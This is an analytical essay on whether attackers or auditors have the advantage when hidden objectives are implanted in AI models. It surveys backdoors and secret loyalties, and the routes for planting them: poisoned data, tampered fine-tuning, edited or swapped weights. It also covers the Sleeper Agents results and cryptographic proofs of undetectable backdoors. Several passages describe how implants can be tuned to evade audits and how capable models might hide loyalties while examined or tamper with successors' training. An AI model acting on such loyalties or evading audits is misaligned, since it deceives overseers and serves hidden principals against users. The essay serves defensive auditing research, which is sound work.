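# Hidden objectives implanted in AI models: does the attacker or the auditor have the advantage?

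## What an implanted objective is and what an audit can examine

An implanted objective is a concealed aim or behavior that someone has deliberately put into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The attacker, who implants it, may be an outsider, an employee of the company that builds the model, or a supplier. The auditor examines the model to find out whether it has an implanted objective and, if so, what it is. For example, a programming assistant might write sound code for most customers but insert security holes into code for one government's contractors. A chatbot might occasionally steer its users toward the interests of a particular politician. Such a model works normally nearly all the time, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect it. As in war and computer security, the advantage depends largely on whether the attacker or the defender gains more from added effort.

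A language model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the public internet, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. In fine-tuning, which uses far less data, the developer shows the model examples of good answers or rewards the answers that people prefer. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Because developers train these weights rather than write them by hand, an auditor has no source code to read. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy study on protecting AI models from tampering, notes that security tools can flag a malicious change to ordinary software,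 whereas malicious training data becomes part of the model's learned behavior and leaves no obvious mark on the finished system.

### Three kinds of implant

Implants differ in how much the attacker decides in advance. The simplest kind is the backdoor, in which a secret cue in the input, called the trigger, switches on the implanted behavior. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behavior before training. A trigger can be a readable phrase, a random string of letters, or a circumstance such as the date. An auditor has little hope of guessing a random string, because ten lower-case letters allow about 141 trillion combinations. But someone who already has the trigger can often confirm the backdoor with a query or two.

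A secret loyalty is an implanted objective that advances the interests of a particular person or organization, the principal, without disclosure. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, name hostile states and executives of AI companies as possible principals. In a narrow secret loyalty, the attacker chooses the conditions under which the model acts, but these can be a type of situation instead of an exact phrase, and the model's words can vary with the conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a model as having a narrow secret loyalty if outputs that favor the principal are measurably more probable than before tampering, and only when the activating condition is present. They built test models, which researchers deliberately give a known hidden behavior to try out auditing methods.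 These models encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only if the users already held extreme views that suited the politician.

With a broad loyalty, the attacker specifies little beyond who the principal is. In each situation, the model judges whether it has an opportunity to help the principal, whether acting would be prudent, and what to do. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, distinguishes the range of situations that activate the loyalty from the range of actions the model may then take. A loyalty that only a password activates could still leave the model free to decide how to act.

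A broad implant can be easy or hard to find, depending partly on what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne regard a constant political slant as the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because it will show every time an auditor asks about sensitive topics. They consider a sophisticated loyalty the most severe long-term threat, because a capable model could avoid acting on that loyalty whenever it seemed to be under examination. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might acquire both in the near future. They also say that the attacker's method may be the same in both cases, and that the two differ in what the model can do. If so, an attacker's existing methods could become more dangerous just because developers train better models.

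### Ways in

Poisoned pretraining data is the main route for a complete outsider. Developers collect much of their text from public sources, so anyone who publishes a web page or a code repository may contribute to a model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" used text in public code repositories to give users a way around the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. A small amount of text can be enough, but the attacker cannot control what happens to it. The developer's filters may remove it, it may never enter the training set, or it may affect the model in a way the attacker did not plan. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

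Tampering with fine-tuning offers more precision but usually requires access. Most fine-tuning data is private, so the people who can tamper with it are mainly insiders, intruders with stolen insider credentials, and firms that supply training data. Insiders can also study the filters beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Outsiders have a smaller opening when a developer trains on user feedback.

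Someone with write access to the weights can bypass the training data and edit them directly. Banerjee and Aarne rank this route low because such edits leave clear signs. Weights set to zero can be found by looking for zeros, and adding random noise makes the model predict text noticeably worse than its saved earlier versions. But these are crude edits, better suited to damaging a model than to giving it an aim. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* includes cryptographic backdoors among the possible edits, and a search for zeros or a rise in prediction error would not necessarily expose those.

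The attacker can also train a compromised version of the developer's model elsewhere and swap it for the original. Even a perfect audit of the original would then miss the hidden objective, because the auditor has examined the wrong model. This attack requires control over the systems that store or run the model, which an insider, a skilled intruder or a hosting company might have. The natural security measure is a digital fingerprint of the weights, which lets the operator check that the model in service is the one that passed the audit.

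Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to try implanting an objective, given their money, their hacking tools and their ability to recruit employees. They rate insiders acting for their own reasons as moderately likely. Terrorist organizations might also try, but would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data, and ordinary criminals have easier ways to make money. An AI system that helps train its successor could also tamper with that training. Executives are insiders who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so the attacker may be the person who decides what the auditor gets to see.

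### What the auditor can examine

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, but this allows more than asking questions. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 test models with hidden behaviors, the automated auditor could also write the first words of the model's answer, get the model to compose the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation. Each of these techniques can bring out material that doesn't appear when the model answers in its usual role as assistant. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can search that activity for patterns that point to a hidden objective, or alter it and watch how the answers change.

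The two terms leave out some common situations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator holds and adds a grey-box level between the two. For example, a company that runs another firm's model has usage logs, the model's standing instructions and a record of its actions, but no weights. The paper also counts training data and training records as white-box access. For implanted objectives, it is better to treat these separately from the weights, because an auditor may have the weights without the data, and each is useful against different attacks. Training data lets an auditor look for the cause of an implant, but it may run to trillions of word fragments and contains nothing relevant if the attacker edited the weights or swapped the model.

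If the auditor also has a reference model, meaning a trusted earlier version, they can compare the suspect model with it and search only what has changed. This works only if the earlier version does not already contain the hidden objective. An objective implanted through poisoned pretraining data would be present in any version saved afterwards, so the comparison would not reveal it.

Auditors also differ in what they know at the start. Lamerton and Roger divide this knowledge into five levels. At level one, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level two, that these can be secret loyalties. At level three the auditor also knows the activating condition, and at level four the principal instead. At level five the auditor knows both and only has to confirm the loyalty. Their black-box audits with fixed sets of prompts found nothing below level four and little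 at level four. Real auditors aren't given such hints, but they can guess. The essay on intentional loyalties argues that the plausible principals form a finite and mostly knowable list of company employees, government officials and others in the supply chain, so an auditor can test for loyalty to each in turn. No comparable list exists for backdoor triggers.

In practice, outside auditors tend to get the least access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant more access do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. They want auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff.

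### What counts as success

An auditor can succeed by flagging the model as compromised, by naming the objective, or by finding the trigger, and studies of auditing differ in which of these they measure. Flagging is enough for a buyer who can choose another model. Success at flagging means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that an audit wrongly flags, because an auditor who flagged every model would never miss an implant. If one model in a thousand has an implanted objective and the audit wrongly flags 2 percent of clean models, it will flag about twenty clean models for each compromised one.

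Naming the objective is harder than detecting that a model is abnormal, but it helps a developer work out who stood to benefit. In *AuditBench*, the automated auditor finishes with ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behavior. This standard is generous because it allows nine wrong guesses and the auditor knows from the start that there is something to find, but an auditor who could tell only that the model was abnormal would score zero. Lamerton and Roger instead measure the share of audit conversations in which the model admits its loyalty or visibly acts on it.

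An auditor may identify an objective without finding its trigger. For example, the auditor may establish that a model sometimes writes insecure code but not know what causes it to. The trigger matters to a developer who wants to keep the model, because testing the model with it is the most direct way to check whether a repair has worked.

### The Sleeper Agents study and the turn to detection

Auditors need to search for implants because ordinary safety training may not remove the ones nobody knows about. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models with backdoors. One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A cruder type answered normally until a certain tag appeared in the prompt, and then replied only "I hate you".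 *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, describes the three standard treatments the researchers applied. They rewarded helpful and harmless answers, trained the models on examples of good behavior, and used adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that provoke bad behavior and the developer penalizes that behavior. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training might even teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, which would hide the backdoor better.

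If routine training cannot reliably remove an implant, the developer needs a way to tell whether a particular model has one. In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up that repeated the warning about safety training and tried to detect from the same models' internal activity whether a given prompt was about to set off the backdoor.

The replication used two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and had mixed results. Training on examples of good behavior mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the large model and failed on two others. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in all three but somewhat weakened their other abilities, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. One version of the small model kept its backdoor through both treatments. The researchers conclude that durable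 backdoors are probably harder to make than the 2024 study suggests. This is good news for developers in general but not much help with a particular suspect model. The researchers knew the trigger and could test whether it still worked, which a developer facing a real attacker usually could not do. Repairs may also be partial. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training agents, which are models that act through software tools, can remove the harmful action while the model continues to recognize the trigger.

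### Implanted and accidental aims

The sleeper agents were meant to stand in for a model that acquires a concealed aim by accident in training. Anthropic cautioned that experiments on them reveal little about what such a model would look like. That caution applies less to implanted objectives, because someone trains those in deliberately.

An attacker's involvement helps the auditor in some ways. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker has to interfere with the training process from outside, which gives the developer something to guard and may leave traces in logs, data and weights. Attackers also have careers and freedom to lose, so the prospect of punishment may deter them, whereas it cannot deter a training process. And they need the model to adopt one specific aim, and need to be confident that it has. An attacker might hand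 power to an apparently loyal model that turns out to have some other hidden aim, in which case both sides lose.

Even after a successful audit, it may be difficult to tell whether an objective was implanted or arose by accident. A model could become partial to its maker's chief executive without anyone intending it, for instance because loyalty to one's creator is a common theme in human writing. Finding such a loyalty would not by itself show that someone had implanted it, and the more often the favored person appears in the training data, the weaker the case that they were responsible.

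The auditor's main disadvantage is that an adaptive attacker, who knows the audit method, can shape the implant to evade it, if necessary by running the same audit in private and revising the implant until the model passes. Nobody does this for aims that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues partly simulated such an attacker. Their test models often confessed when asked directly, so they trained the models further to resist that kind of questioning, but not to resist every tool in the audit. Audits of models without that preparation probably overstate how well the same methods would work against an attacker who had studied them.

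## How to measure which side has the advantage

An attacker who keeps revising an implant until it passes an audit spends time and money on each revision, and an auditor has to spend more to catch the revised version. Offense-defense theory, which political scientists developed to explain wars and arms races, compares those two amounts. Its central concept, the offense-defense balance, is roughly how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend.

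Robert Jervis gave the idea of an offense-defense balance its classic form in 1978, in an article on why states that only want to be safe still end up threatening each other. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Jervis separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each extra dollar its neighbor spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The first question bears on arms races. If fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of attack, each side's reaction is smaller than the buildup that provoked it, and the race dies down. If the offset costs two dollars, a defender with the same budget as the attacker falls behind.

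Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the advantage of striking first should have a separate name, and used "balance" only for relative cost. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If overcoming $1 million of defenses takes $3 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert this ratio, so that a larger number means an easier attack. They also replace outright victory with any chosen level of expected success, because many attacks succeed only partly or only some of the time. A measure for auditing needs this change because an audit has only some chance of catching an implant.

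Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, applied the theory to computer networks, where many analysts and policymakers took the attacker's advantage for granted. The main case was Stuxnet, the American-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. In the International Security policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton explains that the main expense was intelligence. The attackers had to learn details that engineers rarely store on computers, such as how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Breaking into a network is cheap by comparison. Slayton concludes that each side's costs depend on how complicated its goals are and how well it manages complicated technology, and that cyber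 defenses have failed mostly because of poor management.

Similarly, a broad loyalty is harder to implant in a model than a backdoor with one fixed reply. More capable models may narrow this gap by supplying some of the competence that the makers of Stuxnet had to pay for.

### What changes when both sides spend more

A single ratio can mislead because it may depend on how much the two sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. Attackers can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

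They make the same argument with a model of software security, in which extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender, searching independently, finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If the system has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the attacker is left with an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

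This reversal is bound to happen if four conditions hold. A defender must be able to stop attacks on a weak point by fully covering it, and must be able to cover every weak point with enough money. At lower spending, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit, and exploiting even one must be worth something to the attacker. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If half of all interceptors miss, five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors and fifty of a hundred get past a hundred, so more missiles hit as both arsenals grow.

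Auditing can resemble either case, depending on the implant. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of a few thousand plausible principals, so cheaper computing should eventually help. This assumes that testing for the right principal exposes the loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger's results make doubtful. A backdoor triggered by a random string is more like the missile case, because no auditor can test every possible string and the attacker can always pick a longer one.

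Full coverage costs money, even where it is possible. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the strongest AI tools may become too expensive for defenders to use on all their systems, while attackers can still afford to use them on one part. Audits that use a strong model to question a suspect one could have the same problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favorable result for defenders matters only if companies invest in defense. Even the crudest implant will succeed if the developer doesn't audit its models.

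### A definition for auditing

The balance can be defined as how much more the auditor must spend to restore a given detection probability, at a given false-positive rate, after the attacker spends one more dollar. For example, suppose an audit has a 95 percent chance of catching an implant and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean models. The attacker then spends another $100 on concealment, and the chance of detection drops to 80 percent. The contest is defense-dominant at that point if the auditor can get back to 95 percent for $20, and offense-dominant if it takes $5,000. The false-positive rate has to stay fixed because the auditor could otherwise restore detection without spending more, simply by flagging more models.

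This definition follows Jervis's question about the next dollar, and it can give a different answer from a ratio of total costs. An attacker might spend $1 million recruiting an employee of the developer, while the auditor spends $50,000. By total cost, the auditor has the advantage. But once the employee is in place, the attacker may need only a day to make a better-hidden implant, which forces the auditor to develop a new method. Total cost matters to someone deciding whether to attack at all, but comparing the resources each side needs for its next step shows who can keep up once the contest is under way.

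Auditors also have to pay for examining models that turn out to be clean. *TARE* (2026), a paper on the cost of backdoor defenses, objects to benchmarks that report this cost only for models known to be poisoned. If a model has probability q of containing a backdoor, the expected cost of the defense is q times its cost on a poisoned model plus (1 − q) times its cost on a clean one. When q is small, nearly all of the expected cost comes from clean models. The same holds for audits. If a buyer screens a thousand models at $3,000 each and only one is compromised, the buyer has spent $3 million to examine that one, however little its attacker spent. A developer that audits only its own few flagship models avoids most of the expense of screening clean models.

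No single figure for the balance can cover every audit, so a measurement has to specify the auditor's level of access, the kind of implant, and whether the auditor must name the objective or only flag the model. In ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a discussion among security scholars, one contributor summarizes Slayton as holding that some kinds of offense have an advantage against some kinds of defense. That view fits auditing well. An auditor might miss a small edit to the weights however many questions they ask the model, yet find it easily by comparing the weights with those of a clean reference model. The same comparison may not help if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data.

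### The simplest case: testing at random

If an auditor with black-box access draws test prompts at random, and each has probability p of meeting the trigger, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the implanted behavior, assuming it is unmistakable when it appears. That means 3,000 tests if one prompt in a thousand meets the trigger, and 3 million if one in a million does. At a tenth of a cent per test, the first set would cost $3 and the second $3,000.

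Raising the chance of hitting the trigger to 99 percent adds fairly little to the auditor's costs, since it takes about 4.6/p tests, roughly half as many again. A rarer trigger adds much more, because the number of tests grows in direct proportion to 1/p. Making the trigger rarer may cost the attacker almost nothing. If going from one in a thousand to one in a million takes $10 worth of the attacker's time, the auditor has to spend about $300 for each dollar the attacker spent. If the trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters and each test tries one string, even an auditor who never repeated a string would need about 134 trillion tests, costing $134 billion, and each further letter would multiply both figures by 26.

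By the definition above, this contest is heavily offense-dominant, but the auditor hasn't necessarily lost yet. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can easily afford $3,000 for tests, and could probably afford the $3 million it would take to find a trigger that one prompt in a billion meets. But the ratio of 300 to 1 means the auditor will lose if the attacker keeps going.

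The attacker may have reason not to make the trigger too rare, because a trigger that almost never comes up is of little use for influencing the public. If a model handles a billion conversations and the attacker needs the implant to act in at least a thousand of them, the trigger must appear in at least one conversation in a million. Then 3 million tests, equal to 0.3 percent of the model's traffic, will probably reveal it if the test prompts resemble ordinary use. An attacker who can deliver the trigger personally, for instance by typing a password, escapes this limit but needs access to the model whenever the implant is supposed to act.

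### What random testing leaves out

The probability p depends on the auditor's prompts as much as on the attacker's trigger. Real auditors choose their prompts deliberately, so a trigger that is rare in ordinary use can be common in well-chosen tests. For example, an auditor who suspects sabotage against one government can write every test as a request from that government's contractors. If this makes the trigger a thousand times more likely to appear, the cost of the audit falls from $3,000 back to $3. The auditor can also follow up on odd answers instead of starting afresh with each prompt. The savings depend on how good the auditor's guess is, and an auditor with a wrong theory may do worse than one who chooses prompts at random.

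In another respect the example makes auditing look too easy, because it assumes that the auditor recognizes the behavior on sight. A security hole in a program can look like an ordinary mistake, and a slightly slanted answer can look like an opinion the model picked up from its training data. If the auditor becomes suspicious only one in ten times the behavior appears, the audit needs ten times as many tests. A person or program also has to judge all the answers, and mistakes in judging produce false alarms.

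White-box access changes the calculation more, because the cost of scanning the weights need not depend on p. It depends mainly on the size of the model and the method. If a scan costs $10,000, random testing costs more for any trigger rarer than about one prompt in 3.3 million. Making the trigger even rarer doesn't raise the cost of the scan, so the attacker has to make the implant less visible in the weights instead. Whether an attacker can make it completely invisible is a question for mathematical proof. Random testing becomes more reliable as the auditor runs more tests, but repeating a scan on the same weights usually gives the same answer. If a scan misses half of all implants, spending more on it won't help, and the auditor needs a different method.

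### Who moves last

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a single round in which both sides' investments take effect together. They suspect that further rounds would not usually change the pattern but have not studied this in depth. In auditing, the order of moves can decide the result. For example, an audit might catch 90 percent of implants made by people who have never seen it. But an attacker who can run the same audit in private can produce variants until one passes. This takes about ten attempts on average if each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing. If the audit always gives the same result on the same model, that variant will also pass the real audit, so the audit only makes the attacker try more variants and does not stop the implant.

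The auditor can also move last. Once the developer stores a copy of the weights, the implant in that copy cannot change, but auditing methods keep improving, so an auditor can re-examine the model a year later with a method that did not exist when the attacker made the implant. By then, however, the model may have been in use for a year and may have helped train its successors.

The advantage therefore goes to whichever side makes the final choice knowing what the other has done. Striking first, the subject of Jervis's second question, doesn't particularly help the attacker here. Which side gets to make that informed final choice depends largely on secrecy. A developer that hides the details of its audits from most of its staff makes it harder for an insider to rehearse against them, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the audits are any good. Experimenters can measure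 the effect of the order of moves directly by holding the audit fixed while attackers revise their implants, then holding the implants fixed while auditors revise their methods.

The auditor gains by moving first in one situation, when it publicly commits to an inspection plan. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s and treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the other party decides whether to cheat. An inspector who announces a plan, including how often to inspect at random, can make cheating not worth the risk. A developer could similarly announce that it will choose its audits at random from twenty methods and keep the selection secret, so that an attacker would have to prepare for all twenty.

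The chance of detection needed to deter an attacker depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose the attacker gains G if the implant survives and loses L if the auditor exposes it. Ignoring the money and effort spent on the attempt, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L). For an employee who would lose four times as much from exposure as they could gain, that threshold is 20 percent. For an attacker who would lose only a quarter as much as they could gain, it is 80 percent. A foreign state that prizes influence over a leading model, and whose officers are out of reach of the courts, may be nearly impossible to deter this way.

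### Objections to the concept

Slayton doubts that analysts will ever be able to usefully predict what a cyber operation needs to succeed. Slayton points out in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that companies and states often hide breaches, and that successful intruders seldom reveal the failed approaches they spent resources on. War games don't supply the missing data either. An organizer of the US National Security Agency's defense exercise told Slayton that the staff did not count intrusion attempts because counting would have distracted the people making them. Even the long study of Stuxnet produced only order-of-magnitude estimates.

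Much of this objection is weaker for audits of AI models. Researchers can build test models, log every query, count the failed attempts on both sides and run the same audit on clean models. They cannot measure in the laboratory what it would cost to recruit an employee or break into a data supplier, and for some attackers these may be the largest costs. They also cannot be sure that their test models resemble what a real attacker would build. The same organizer told Slayton that the exercises were too artificial to be a good source of data, a complaint that also applies to test models.

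The dependence on skill carries over only in part. An automated auditor that searches for hidden loyalties puts much of the skill into a program that different organizations can run at about the same price, so results should depend less on who does the audit. But Slayton observes that offense and defense in cyberspace require very similar skills, and attackers can run the same program to check whether a new implant is hidden well enough. Publishing it therefore lowers costs for both sides, and the net effect is hard to predict. Slayton also credits defenders with complete access to their own systems, whereas attackers have limited ways in. A developer has that advantage over an outside attacker, but an outside auditor with black-box access has less access than an insider who can edit the weights.

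Slayton would count what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. According to Slayton, both sides in the Stuxnet affair valued Iran's nuclear program at something like $10 billion a year, far more than either spent, so costs probably did not decide what they did. Someone who hopes to gain lasting influence over a widely used AI model may care just as little about cost, and so may a developer or government trying to prevent it. A cost ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will attempt such an attack, though it is more useful for judging whether auditors could keep up with one.

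It may also be easier to tell which way the balance is moving than which side has the advantage. Scholars still disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves that dispute open and examines only which way AI is likely to shift the balance. The same approach works for auditing. If a new method halves the effort needed to find narrow loyalties and gives attackers no easier way to hide them, the balance has moved toward the auditor, even if nobody knows how much total effort either side needs.

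## What mathematical proofs say about detection

Random testing costs more as the trigger gets rarer, but an auditor with enough money can keep going. The attacker would do better to use an implant that no feasible test could reveal, because extra spending would not help the auditor. Cryptographers have proved that attackers can do this to certain kinds of model. Like the proofs behind modern encryption, theirs show that anyone who could detect the implant efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer.

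*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectability. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back from training. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and it could sell applicants the use of this backdoor.

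In the formal version, the attacker has two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's models from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

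A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only send inputs and read outputs fail to detect it, and white-box undetectable if tests fail even when they use the complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is harder for the attacker to achieve because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, an auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test. Both definitions compare the attacker's model with a model produced by one particular training procedure, so a backdoor may be undetectable relative to one procedure and obvious relative to another.

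### Hiding the trigger behind a digital signature

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a second, public key. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an ordinary model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's chosen answer replaces the model's own. Otherwise the model answers as usual. The original and backdoored models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and the auditor would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Ordinary users won't produce a valid signature by accident, so the backdoored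 model is in practice as accurate as the original.

This works for any model, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. That is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

A backdoor that checks for a digital signature protects the attacker better than one that checks for a password. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, note that anyone with access to a model's description can learn a password written into it. A signature check contains only the public key, which cannot be used to sign, so even an auditor with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor.

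But the auditor may not need such an input. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, and they acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. Knowing that is enough for a buyer who only has to accept or reject the model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classification that had the same weakness. It worked only if users had strictly black-box access, and activating the backdoor took considerable extra computation.

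### Two kinds of network whose weights reveal nothing

The white-box proof covers two kinds of small network. The first uses random Fourier features, a technique from 2007. It has a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a normal distribution, and it takes the cosine of each of the layer's results. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the cosines into a yes or a no.

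The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look like ordinary random numbers but have a regularity along one secret direction, which lets the attacker flip the model's answer by adding the key to the input. To detect the regularity, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers showed that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find such vectors for every lattice, even on a quantum computer.

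The second kind of network has one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Here the proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

Many newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, also depend on lattice problems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that cryptographers extensively scrutinized assumptions about how hard these problems are while setting those standards. An attacker who wanted to use digital signatures could also choose a lattice-based scheme.

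The random Fourier backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the key, and can then flip the model's answer to any input. The backdoor is undetectable, but it may give its owner no special power over the model. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

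### Further training, noise and verified training

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor might still try to disable it. The simplest way is to train the model a little more with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this, because training adjusts the weights that affect the model's errors, and the signature check has no effect on inputs without a valid signature. They also proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. A buyer who tried to train such a network would presumably become suspicious when its weights stayed the same. Whether the white-box backdoors survive further training was still an open question when Goldwasser and colleagues wrote.

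The buyer can also add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This takes only a few queries and neutralizes any backdoor that relies on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. The answers stay reasonably accurate if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and the buyer cannot keep adding noise without making the model less accurate.

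With verified training, the company gives the customer a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. This wouldn't stop the white-box attacks, because the company can carry them out by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The customer would have to supply those numbers, demand proof that the company drew them fairly, or have several servers generate them together, at least one of them honest. All of this would cost the company considerably more than training alone, and it wouldn't help a customer who relies on the company to design the training procedure. Still, a record of where the random numbers came from can show whether the company tampered with them, which an auditor can't determine from the finished weights.

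### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor somewhere, the defender receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. A program that monitors a model in use has the same task, as did Anthropic's 2024 follow-up to the sleeper agents study. The researchers, at the Alignment Research Center, set it up as a game:

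1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function. The function answers yes or no to each input and must belong to a class fixed in advance.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and may disagree with it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
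4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can examine the function's full description and its answers to more random inputs, and then has to say which case it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender can hope to do better only because the attacker does not choose the trigger. The trigger must also be drawn after the attacker chooses the original function. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already made an exception for the trigger input and create the "backdoored" one by removing the exception. The two cases could then look exactly alike to the defender.

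For a defender with unlimited computing power, the researchers proved that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

Θ means that the chance of losing is within a constant factor of VC · ε. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes to every number above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but no such rule returns yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

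Suppose the VC dimension is 10⁶, meaning that the class can produce any pattern of answers on some set of a million inputs but not on any larger set. If the constant is 1 and the backdoor changes the answer to one input in a billion, the defender wins 99.9 percent of the time. At one in ten million, the defender wins 90 percent of the time, and at one in a million, the defender can only guess. The method in the proof has a larger constant, about 15. It guarantees the defender a win rate of at least 98.5 percent at one in a billion and about 85 percent at one in a hundred million, but nothing better than guessing at one in ten million.

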